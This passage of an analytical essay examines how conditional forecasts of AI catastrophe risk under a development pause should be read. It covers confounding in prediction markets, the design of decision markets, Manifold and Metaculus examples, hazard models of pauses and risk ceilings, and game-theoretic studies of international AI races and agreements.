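P(catastrophe | no pause) = (0.10 × 60% + 0.45 × 10%) / 0.55 ≈ 19%

If someone instead imposes the pause, or rules it out, without regard to the danger, the two kinds of world stay equally likely:

Risk with an imposed pause = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

Risk with no pause imposed = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

Well-informed traders would price the two contracts at 36 and 19 cents. A legislator who mistook the price difference for the effect of a pause would vote against one, even though a pause would cut the risk by 12.5 percentage points. The traders' prices would still be correct, because someone who heard in 2030 that governments had paused, and knew nothing else, should raise their estimate of the risk to 36%. The news would mean that they probably live in a dangerous world.

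The error can also make a pause look more effective than it is. Suppose governments are more likely to pause in mild worlds, perhaps because the trust that makes a treaty possible also makes AI safer. If the chance of a pause is 10% in dangerous worlds and 80% in mild ones, the observed risk is 9% with a pause and 51% without one. The pause then appears to reduce risk by 42 percentage points, although it still reduces it by only 12.5.

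### The published objection

Medicine has the same problem. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little. Statisticians write the probability of A when B is observed as P(A | B), and the probability of A when someone brings B about as P(A | do(B)). Dynomight objects that conditional markets estimate the first, while decisions need the second. Anders_H made the same point in a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with an invented election in which futarchy leads a society to the wrong choice.

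A 2022 market shows how hard conditional prices can be to interpret. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* reports that traders put the chance of someone launching a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and that other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. Traders probably feared that NATO and Russian planes would clash. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought and might go on to send tanks. The two prices don't show how much of the difference in risk came from the no-fly zone itself and how much came from what declaring it would have revealed about NATO's leaders.

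A government could promise to do whatever the market recommends, so that its hidden motives no longer matter. Dynomight uses two coins to argue that this doesn't solve the problem. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% likely) or always lands tails (41% likely). After a week of trading, the organiser flips whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pays $1 if it lands heads, and cancels all trades on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader who expects others to discover which way coin B lands should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay out. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

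Bolton Bailey tested this by running such a market and revealing the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid coin B far above coin A even though they all knew A had the better odds. After the reveal, the closing prices reflected the coins' true chances.

Traders may also have a reason to lie. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that decision markets don't reward accuracy the way ordinary prediction markets do. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example. A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the better forecast, and pays experts for improving the forecast of the option it chooses. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert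 to report agrees with the wind forecast but believes solar's chance is only one third. If this expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind and pays the expert nothing, because the expert didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely reports that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect a reward.

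The same could happen with an AI policy. A trader who knew that a planned pause was riskier than its market price implied could earn more by exaggerating the danger of not pausing than by honestly persuading the government to drop the plan.

Changing the payment formula isn't enough to fix this. Chen and colleagues prove that a market can make honesty the best strategy for every forecast only if every option always has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, nobody can test forecasts about it, so experts have no reason to make them accurate. Dynomight proves a related result for markets that cancel trades when the final price is too low. If two traders agree about everything that happens when trades stand but disagree about what would have happened when the market cancels them, they will pay the same price under any payment formula, because their disagreement never affects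 what they receive.

### Deciding just after the market closes

Hanson agrees that the coin prices are biased but thinks organisers can usually avoid the problem. The bias arises only when new information appears after traders set prices and someone then uses it to decide. He recommends letting people with inside information trade, announcing the decision time, and deciding immediately after traders set prices. If the date is uncertain, the organiser can hold a market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

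In the pause example, suppose the governments' extra evidence is a test of how controllable AI is, and traders see the result too. An alarming result raises the chance of a dangerous world to eight in nine. If nothing else related to the danger affects the decision, the prices will then be about 36 cents with a pause and 54 cents without one. After a reassuring result, they will be about 11 cents with a pause and 19 cents without one. The original market's 36% and 19% were reasonable estimates, but the 36% applied after an alarming result and the 19% after a reassuring one. Traders can now compare each with the price for the other policy after the same result.

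This is a good remedy for a board deciding next week whether to dismiss its chief executive. It helps much less with estimating today what a pause in 2030 would do, because governments will base their decision on accidents and tests that haven't happened yet. Letting officials trade also gives them a reason to choose the policy that makes their bets pay.

A commenter on Dynomight's post offers a narrower defence, using the example of a market for selecting a cancer treatment. In the example, amputating the left leg is almost always a bad idea but would be the best treatment if certain scans came back a particular way. Traders can safely bid up the amputation contract while it is far from winning, because they will get their money back unless the scans support it. Once the price is high enough for amputation to win before the scans arrive, they should sell. So the best treatment might still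 win, although the prices for unlikely treatments are unreliable.

Even if that is right, it helps people who want to choose a policy more than people who want a risk figure. Even under this defence, prices can be wrong for unlikely policies, and most of the policies that matter here, including Plan A, are unlikely.

### Choosing some policies at random

Randomising the decision fixes the problem, for the same reason it works in medical trials. Dynomight suggests that a decision-maker announce in advance that they will roll a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker decides however they like, including by following the prices. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin flip decides. Traders then know that their money is at stake only when the choice of policy carries no information about the world, so their prices estimate imposed figures.

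Chen and colleagues keep experts' incentives the same for every option by dividing each payment by the probability that the decision-maker would choose that option. If an option with a 5% chance is chosen, an expert who made a forecast about it receives 20 times the normal reward or penalty. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

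The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the decision-maker can give the option with the best forecast a much higher probability than the others, so bad choices are rare. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a futarchy would otherwise adopt, since abandoning a planned change usually does less harm than making an unwanted one. This gives good estimates of what happens without the change, but estimates of what happens with it could still be biased. One reader asks whether even the estimates without the change would be good unless traders bet specifically on the random rejections.

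If bets stand only one time in a thousand, traders also need a thousand times as much at stake to have the same incentive. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests running a thousand markets on different questions and letting only one, chosen at random, stand. Traders could then use the same money in all of them.

No government is likely to decide at random whether to sign a treaty with China, and Dynomight hopes NATO won't randomise its no-fly zones. A regulator could more easily choose at random which AI companies to inspect first, and the market could then estimate how inspections affect security breaches at each company. The market couldn't estimate the effect of inspections on extinction in this way, because extinction would happen to inspected and uninspected companies alike.

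### Conditional markets about AI

Markets on AI policy exist, mostly on Manifold, where people trade with play money. Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* had four outcomes, one for each combination of whether a California AI safety bill became law and whether Meta openly released its Llama 4 model. Hanson had proposed this design in 1996. The last column below is the price of an open release divided by the total for its row.

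| | Llama 4 open | Llama 4 not open | Chance of open release given this |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 4% | 4% | 50% |
| SB 1047 does not become law | 71% | 21% | 77% |

The law might well have discouraged open release, but the 27-point gap is weak evidence that it did. If the two prices in the top row had been 5% and 3%, the conditional figure would have been 63% instead of 50%. When a policy is unlikely, small errors in its price become large errors in the risk conditional on it. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) recommends such joint markets over ones that refund traders, but the ratio of two joint prices is still conditional on observing the policy rather than imposing it.

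Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 "cover" models/fine-tuned models from more than 10* was a market on how widely the law would apply by the end of the decade. Because of the veto, it resolved as "N/A", and the predictions of its 13 traders were never tested. Another question, listed beside Manifold's *Will California pass an AI safety bill*, was much closer to a conditional risk figure. That question was whether AI would cause $500 million in damage by the end of 2026, conditional on SB 1047 becoming law. Its condition also failed because of the veto.

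Markets conditional on a pause would usually end in refunds too. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, which had a deadline at the end of 2025, stood at 4% at one point, even though a pause of any length would have counted. Suppose a contract conditional on that pause cost 20 cents and a trader knew it was worth 30. The expected profit would be 10 cents if the pause happened, but only 0.4 cents after allowing for the 96% chance of a refund, so few people would do much research before trading.

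Manifold also copied several questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees project. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, a market on whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, had these prices, among others:

| Condition | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI disempowers people by administrative means before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
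| Developers shut down an AI for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |

The price conditional on a shutdown is over three times the price conditional on no shutdown. As in the answers from the institute's experts, the difference presumably reflects what a shutdown would reveal about AI, not any harm the shutdown would do.

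The prices are also inconsistent with one another. The overall risk must lie between the two figures in each row, so the second row puts it between 13% and 45% and the third between 5% and 13%. Only 13% satisfies both, which would mean that revenue is certain to keep doubling and that nobody will shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050. Only two people had traded in this market, so nobody had corrected this.

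Metaculus, where forecasters earn points instead of money, attracts more people to such questions. On one question, 329 forecasters gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if it occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95%. Forecasts can vary widely even when they assume that a catastrophe has already happened. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a question about whether AI would be to blame for such a catastrophe. A quarter of forecasters answered 15% or less, and another quarter answered 75% or more. Neither question is conditional on a policy.

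Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* includes a policy among its answers. Traders gave a 17% chance to an effective international moratorium, 33% to an AI winter (a long slump in progress) and 27% to benign superintelligence. Because the question assumes survival, the 17% is roughly the chance of a moratorium given survival, whereas a government would want the chance of survival given a moratorium. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving until 2035 and would credit the moratorium in every surviving world that had one. Survival given a moratorium is then about 91% likely if a moratorium has a 15% chance of happening, but only about 54% likely if it has a 25% chance.

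### Why extinction markets cannot pay out

A contract that pays $1 if everyone dies is worthless to its owner, because it pays nothing if humanity survives and nobody is left to collect if it doesn't. A trader who cares only about money should refuse to buy it at any price, however likely they think extinction is. Someone who sells it keeps the money in every future where money has a use. In a market of such traders, the price would fall to about zero.

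Catastrophes that leave survivors have a milder form of this problem. Let p be the true probability of the catastrophe and v the value of a dollar afterwards, compared with a dollar in a world that avoids it. A trader who wants to maximise the value of their money will be indifferent to the contract at the price

q = pv / (pv + 1 − p)

The price equals the probability if money keeps its value (v = 1), and is 0 whatever the probability if money becomes worthless (v = 0). If money after the catastrophe is worth a tenth as much, the 36% and 19% probabilities from the pause example become prices of about 5 and 2 cents. So a low price in such a market is poor evidence that the risk is low.

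Manifold's prices are far above zero, but they are not much more informative. Someone certain that humanity will survive could bet against the contract that was priced at 66% in its population market. They would pay 34 to receive 100 in 2100, a return of about 1.5% a year, and might get only their money back if the condition failed. Betting against one priced at 8% would return about 0.1% a year. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) point out in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* that traders in long-term contracts need to earn at least the ordinary rate of interest. Hardly anyone therefore has a financial reason to correct these prices, whether they are too high or too low.

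Awarding points doesn't solve the problem either. Metaculus encourages people to report their true beliefs, but a forecaster who only wanted a high score would put the probability of extinction close to zero, because if extinction happened, nobody would be alive to see the bad score.

Organisers can ask about smaller harms, such as $500 million in damage, that traders would survive to pay or collect on. A contract also needs an outcome that people can check. Fradkin and colleagues say a market on whether AI "caused" a rise in sales would fail because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. They prefer contracts on published statistics, such as employment in a particular occupation.

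*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests paying experts for forecasts of observable proxies for a decision's consequences. This separates their payment from the decision, so the decision-maker can always choose the option that looks best. For extinction, though, this would first require a good proxy, and the results of the conditional trees project suggest that one is hard to find.

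Another approach settles bets using other participants' forecasts rather than the observed outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that one such market design rewards honesty only if participants have a common prior, meaning that they would agree if they had all seen the same evidence. AI forecasters don't seem to have a common prior, since even *AI 2040*'s co-authors disagree widely about the risk in a race.

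### Saying which reading is meant

Forecasters can show whether a conditional figure is observed or imposed by naming the cause of the policy. "If I learned that governments had paused in 2030, I would put the risk at 36%" is an observed figure. "If governments paused in 2030 because of an election fought over other issues, I would put it at 22.5%" is an imposed one, because the election is unrelated to how dangerous AI is. "If there is a pause, the risk is 36%" could be either, and most listeners would probably take it as a claim about the effect of a pause.

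Even a very detailed condition can leave unclear whether the policy is observed or imposed. Abaluck proposes that each forecast specify the outcome, its severity, the deadline, the area and the AI's causal role. The example is the chance of a biological incident that kills at least a million people if OpenAI deploys a future model, GPT-7, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. OpenAI might do this because tests had found the model harmless, or because the company had become reckless. A forecaster who treats the policy as observed would consider both possibilities, but one who treats it as imposed would assume that someone removed the safeguards whatever the tests had found. Specifying the AI's causal role doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the requirement is that access to GPT-7 contributed to the deaths, not that the missing safeguards did.

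Abaluck agrees that forecasts of what a policy would change are more relevant to decisions, but expects them to depend heavily on the policy's details. An author who estimates the risk under an imposed policy therefore has to describe the policy in detail and also say what stays fixed. In the pause example, the 50% chance of living in a dangerous world stays fixed.

Authors who know what drives both the policy and the risk can publish the figures for each kind of world, along with the probability of that world and the chance of a pause in it. Readers can then calculate both the observed and the imposed figures. Otherwise, an author who gives imposed figures next to a p(doom) should warn readers that the imposed figures, weighted by the chance of a pause, may not average to the p(doom). With a 45% chance of a pause, the observed figures average to the true overall risk of about 27%, but the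 imposed figures average to about 29%.

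## Mathematical models of catastrophe risk under a pause

A mathematical model treats a pause as an imposed condition, because its author changes the policy and keeps everything else the same. In a market or a survey, it can be unclear whether the pause is imposed or observed. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built such a model in 2026 and used it to calculate the probability of catastrophe under several policies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the model to a single group of leading AI developers, and *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country that is trying to catch up. The two papers share an author, a model and most of their inputs, so neither independently supports the other.

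### From monthly hazard to probability

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12 and a catastrophe probability P of about 11%. P is slightly lower than H because a catastrophe can only happen once, and the gap grows as H rises. A P of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39, and halving that H lowers P only to 50%.

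In the model, the hazard at any moment depends on how capable AI is, how fast it is improving and how much people have learned about making it safe:

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

The first term, h, is what Gan calls state hazard, the danger of having AI of the current capability in use, which builds up for as long as people use it. The second term is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It equals k, the danger per unit of capability gained, multiplied by v, the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger in the same proportion.

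A pause sets v to zero, so step hazard stops. Safety research continues, which raises S and makes every later system less dangerous. But state hazard also continues, since existing AI stays in use. A pause therefore helps only if the extra knowledge prevents more hazard later than the wait adds now. If a rival keeps developing AI during the pause, the hazard from its development adds to the total.

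### Where the inputs come from

Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for domestic regulation. It supposes that a full-speed takeoff, from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of AI takeover. Regulation based on safety cases could reduce that risk to about 40%. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough under stated safeguards. The project says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of the problem, and offers these numbers "for the sake of example". *AI 2040*'s comparison of plans also gives a 75% risk for a race, but that figure is a judgment too.

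The model needs to know how much protection a month of safety research provides, and nobody has measured this. Gan inferred it by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with normal safety research and no growth in computing power, would also lower the risk to 40%. That requires each month of research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The calculation is:

- Waiting for a year with the first, relatively harmless system adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard.
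- The knowledge from that year cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493.
- The total is 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40%.

Gan assumed, rather than derived from the model, that one pause would greatly reduce risk. This assumption was based on a figure that the AI Futures Project had given for a different policy. The model can be used to work out what the assumption implies for other pauses.

### Pausing together and pausing alone

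In the two-country model, the follower is half as productive at safety research as the leader. If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. The leader's AI accounts for 67 percentage points of this and the follower's for 13.

If the leader pauses alone for the full 12 months that its lead allows, the risk falls to 29%. This is below 40% mainly because the leader moves its research computing power into safety during the pause. If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27%, only slightly lower. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause.

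Gan repeated the calculation for a takeoff that would last 36 months at full speed instead of 18. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts are shorter, at nine to 18 months, but the project also gives a one in ten chance of a takeoff longer than 3.6 years or, with other settings, 15.5 years.

| Policy | Risk with an 18-month takeoff | Risk with a 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
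| The leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months and comply | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months and comply | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The risk under each mutual pause roughly quadruples, although the policy is the same. Someone who reports "the risk under a two-year pause" without stating the length of takeoff could mean 7% or 26%.

To compare slow and fast takeoffs, Gan held fixed the 75% risk for a single country at full speed, the 40% risk after a 12-month pause, the growth of computing power, the follower's six-month lag and the year it needs to catch up. Gan then refitted the speed of progress, the productivity of safety research and the rate at which the follower learns from the leader. These figures therefore don't show that slow takeoffs are more dangerous than fast ones.

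A longer takeoff gives researchers more time to make AI safe, so the full-speed risk can stay at 75% only if the technology is more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* puts the state hazard of the final system, before any safety knowledge, at 2.82 a month for the short takeoff and 9.08 a month for the long one. If Gan had kept this hazard fixed, the extra research time would have lowered the risk.

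The follower is worst affected, because it faces the more dangerous technology while learning at only half the leader's rate. Its AI accounts for 8.9 of the 10.3 percentage points of risk under a 36-month mutual pause with the long takeoff. If the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, the risk would be 1.5% with the long takeoff and 1.6% with the short one. A treaty clause about safety research could therefore affect the risk more than a doubling of the takeoff's length does, but a forecaster could call the treaty "a three-year pause" with or without that clause.

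The risk depends even more on what happens after one country finishes its takeoff. All the figures in the table assume that the danger from both countries then ends, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere. If the other country instead remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, the risk with an 18-month takeoff is 99% in a race, 94% if the leader pauses alone and 79% after a 24-month mutual pause. The same mutual pause therefore leaves a risk of about 7% or 79% depending on this assumption, so the condition has to cover what happens after the pause as well as the pause itself.

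### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred regulation is a risk ceiling. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the existential risk from its activities, and the government would require the company to keep that estimated risk below a limit, such as 1% a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling and a deadline, where the deadline requires that no stage of AI development arrive more than 12 months late. The allowed delay represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

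Gan's ceiling limits the total hazard to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, but this doesn't guarantee a low cumulative risk. An 18-month takeoff could last up to 30 months with the permitted delay. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling throughout, it would add up to about 1.48, and the probability of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than with no regulation.

The actual risk depends on how developers comply. Both of the following methods stay below Gan's ceiling and use exactly 12 months of delay.

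| How developers stay below the ceiling | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Slow down whenever the hazard reaches the ceiling, and move the spare computing power into safety research | 64.5% |
| Do only safety research for the first 12 months, then follow the normal schedule with all spare computing power on safety | 2% |

The second method works because computing power doubles every six months. After a year's wait, developers can reproduce the original schedule with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. But customers would get no AI services until month 30, which Gan estimates would reduce the value of five years of services by 13%.

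The ceiling may also be impossible to meet. Without safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. At the assumed productivity, reducing it to the ceiling would take 17.2 months even if all computing power went to safety. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumed, no method can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. At 69% or more, the second method can. Between those figures, the paper does not establish whether any method can.

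If safety research is half as productive as assumed, slowing down at the ceiling raises the risk from 75% to about 82%, because developers spend many months with highly capable AI that they are slow to make safe. They also miss the deadline, using 25 months of delay. But this calculation adjusts the underlying danger of AI to keep the full-speed risk at 75%. If the underlying danger stays fixed instead, less productive research raises the full-speed risk to about 94%, and slowing down at the ceiling lowers it to 88%. Whether slowing down raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on whether the full-speed risk or the underlying danger is held constant.

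A racing rival can also reverse the effect. In the two-country model, a risk ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own AI when Gan ignores the follower, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97% when the follower races. The ceiling slows the leader late in takeoff, which gives the follower time to catch up when both countries' systems are most dangerous. Anyone reporting a figure for "a risk ceiling" has to state whether other countries adopt one.

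### When to start a pause

Starting a pause early is cheap in Gan's model because early systems are not very dangerous. Capability grows slowly for about 15 months and then quickly, so three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. The value of an extra month of pausing is

hazard saved = m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still to come and w is the hazard of waiting with the current system. At the start, A is large and w is tiny. If developers move their research computing power into safety, a month's pause saves 0.255 of cumulative hazard. The saving falls as takeoff continues and becomes negative after month 16.7, when the current system is dangerous and little of the takeoff remains to protect.

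The best date for a pause can change if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, or if knowledge about weak systems applies poorly to strong ones. Gan tested both possibilities for a 12-month pause in one country, after which developers resume their original schedule a year late.

| Productivity of safety research | Knowledge that still applies to the final system | Best month to start | Risk with the best start |
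|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% |
| Triples during takeoff | All | 0 | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Triples during takeoff | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last case, and even there an immediate pause would leave a risk of 30%. With a 36-month takeoff, the best time to start the pause in that case moves to month 26, and waiting lowers the risk by about six percentage points. How much knowledge carries over matters more than the start date, since with constant productivity, losing half of that knowledge doubles the risk.

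This bears on a disagreement about when to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project most wants to slow it late in takeoff, when the systems are more dangerous but can also help with research. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) also leans towards acting late. Its abstract, quoted by Marginal Revolution (2026), advises moving quickly to human-level AI in many cases, then pausing briefly before full deployment. In Gan's model, better late research doesn't by itself justify waiting. Early lessons must also stop applying to later systems, and researchers could look for evidence of that by testing how well today's safety methods work on each new generation of AI.

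### A pause in which researchers learn nothing

Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%, even if safety research achieves nothing. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so AI passes through the dangerous later stages faster once development resumes, which reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.201.

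A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead, because developers then have more dangerous systems while they wait. A pause that starts at month 15 adds 7.7 points to the risk.

The benefit of the early pause depends on the questionable assumption that step hazard for a given gain in capability is the same however fast the gain happens. Under this assumption, a faster takeoff is safer if nobody is learning anything. The AI Futures Project assumes the opposite when it worries about "dry tinder", the chips that accumulate during a slowdown. Gan acknowledges that the early pause could add risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. The 4.7 points are therefore weak evidence for a pause, though they show that forecasters need to estimate the speed of the later takeoff.

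### Which results survive different assumptions

Gan treats the 75% as the upper end of a range. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% risk of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5–10%. In another paper that uses the model, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan varies the full-speed risk while assuming that a 12-month pause always removes the same proportion of the cumulative hazard, about 63%. The remaining risk is then

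risk with the pause = 1 − (1 − full-speed risk)^0.37

The risk with a pause is 40% if the full-speed risk is 75%, and about 10% if the full-speed risk is 25%. The pause is therefore safer than full speed in both cases, lowering the risk by 35 and about 15 percentage points respectively.

The safety ranking of the policies in the two-country table is also fairly stable. A long mutual pause is safer than a leader pausing alone, which is safer than a race, whether takeoff lasts 18 or 36 months. With an 18-month takeoff, the ranking is the same even if the danger continues after the first country finishes.

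For policies within one country, Gan tried ten versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research and about danger after takeoff. Each policy in the next table uses 12 months of delay. Compute floors require developers to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and safety research. A research lag lets developers use only older AI systems to do AI research.

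| Policy | Least favourable change in risk | Most favourable change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pause with safety research | 21 points lower | 68 points lower |
| Compute floors | 15 points lower | 71 points lower |
| Research lag | 12 points higher | 36 points lower |
| Risk ceiling, met by slowing down | 24 points higher | 74 points lower |

A regulator can learn more from whether each policy in this table raises or lowers risk than from the size of the change. Policies that put computing power into safety research early lower the risk in all ten versions, while policies that mainly delay the end of takeoff can raise it. But the first result depends on how productive safety research is. All ten versions assume it is at least a quarter as productive as in Gan's original assumption, and at a hundredth of the original level, compute floors raise the risk by almost five points.

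The ten versions also share the same basic equation, in which safety knowledge multiplies all danger by a common factor. The policies might rank differently if some dangers don't respond to research, or if researchers wrongly believe that a system is safe. The model shows how the policies compare if AI risk behaves as the equation describes. It isn't evidence that a two-year pause would leave a 6.7% risk, and the decimal place reflects only the precision of the calculation.

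### Whether countries would agree to pause

The figures for mutual pauses don't estimate how likely such a pause is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. It takes the risk of catastrophe as given and derives the conditions under which two self-interested states would stop racing. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

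In this game, each state can race or pause. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. A state that pauses can still win by getting superintelligence first, through a slower route that carries no risk. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe imposes a loss of C on both states.

If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

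C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × (1 − p) − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, r is the risk from racing, p is the state's chance of winning if both pause, and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. A second formula gives the cost at which pausing is best even if the rival races. The table applies both formulas to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with σ = 0.1. Only the 15% row uses the paper's own value for the risk.

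| Risk from racing | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

With a 15% risk of catastrophe, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. If one state is well ahead, it may also pause out of caution while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

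Raising the assumed risk from 15% to 30% makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but pausing alone much harder to justify. The model assumes that taking more risk speeds up development, so a state that accepts more risk gains a larger advantage over a rival that pauses. Whether reckless development is that much faster is an empirical question that the model does not address.

The 15% comes from surveys of researchers, whose median estimate for extinction was about 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents weren't asked about a race. If they allowed for some restraint, as Toby Ord did, their answers understate the danger of racing. Roussel and colleagues have used something close to an unconditional p(doom) as the risk conditional on racing.

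The game also doesn't give the probability that governments would choose a pause. For that, someone would have to estimate how likely governments are to hold each view of the costs and the winner's advantage, and how often they would choose the pause when both outcomes are stable. Roussel and colleagues argue only that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, because experts, voters and governments have shown more concern about AI since 2023. Their examples include President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked.

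*Agreements Have a Clock* uses a game between two countries to model whether a pause would last. Both countries pay for monitoring to catch secret development. Because computing power grows during the pause, a secret project by the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start but under six months after two years. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive and more expensive. In Gan's main example, a planned 36-month pause stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the pause going until too little of it remains for a cheat to catch up, while doubling the cost would prevent any agreement. These dates depend on invented values for what each country wants.

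The 2.3% risk for a 36-month pause assumes that both countries comply throughout. In this example, they would do so only if monitoring became cheaper or the terms improved. The length of takeoff has a large effect on the risk but moves the end of cooperation by less than a week.

Both games show that the odds of each plan and the risks conditional on those plans can depend on each other. A government that expects a race to be disastrous has more reason to sign a treaty, so a forecaster who raises the risk of a race may also need to raise the odds of a pause. But a higher race risk can also weaken the threat that deters cheating. When Gan puts the model's own 80% race risk into the agreement game, the leader would initially rather stay paused than restart a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat to respond to cheating isn't credible until about six months of safety research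 have made a race more survivable. At a race risk of 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but countries gain so little from cooperating that, at the same monitoring cost, the agreement becomes unsupportable almost immediately.

### Dangers that continue during a halt

Gan and Roussel's group count only catastrophes caused by AI. A forum post by hadad (2026), *P(doom | no AGI) > 0*, objects that people who favour stopping AI often forget the other ways humanity could die. It suggests that in 10 to 20 years researchers might learn to make mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, which a terrorist group or rogue state could release. Nuclear war could also leave civilisation too weak to survive a later disaster.

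According to the post, humanity has to get AI right only once, and well-behaved AI could then help with the other dangers. Without it, people would have to handle all of those dangers by themselves indefinitely. The author concludes that anyone who puts the risk of extinction from advanced AI between 5% and 95% should move somewhat towards a slowdown like Plan A and away from a halt like Plan S, and that above 95% a permanent halt may be a reasonable trade-off.

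How much other existential risks matter during a pause depends on its length. Ord estimates the risk over the next hundred years at one in six for all existential catastrophes and one in ten for unaligned AI, which leaves roughly 7% for everything else, or less than 0.1% a year. In Gan's main scenario, extending a mutual pause from 24 to 36 months lowers the risk from AI by 4.4 percentage points, and the extra year of exposure to other dangers would cancel only a small part of that. Extending the pause again to 48 months lowers the risk from AI by another 0.8 points, still several times the added risk.

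Over a century-long halt, by contrast, the other dangers would add about 7%. Only the part that AI would have prevented counts against the halt, since many of these dangers would continue for a while even with advanced AI. AI could also make some of them worse, for example by helping people design weapons. So the objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause of a few years, and readers need to know how long a halt would last before they can apply it.

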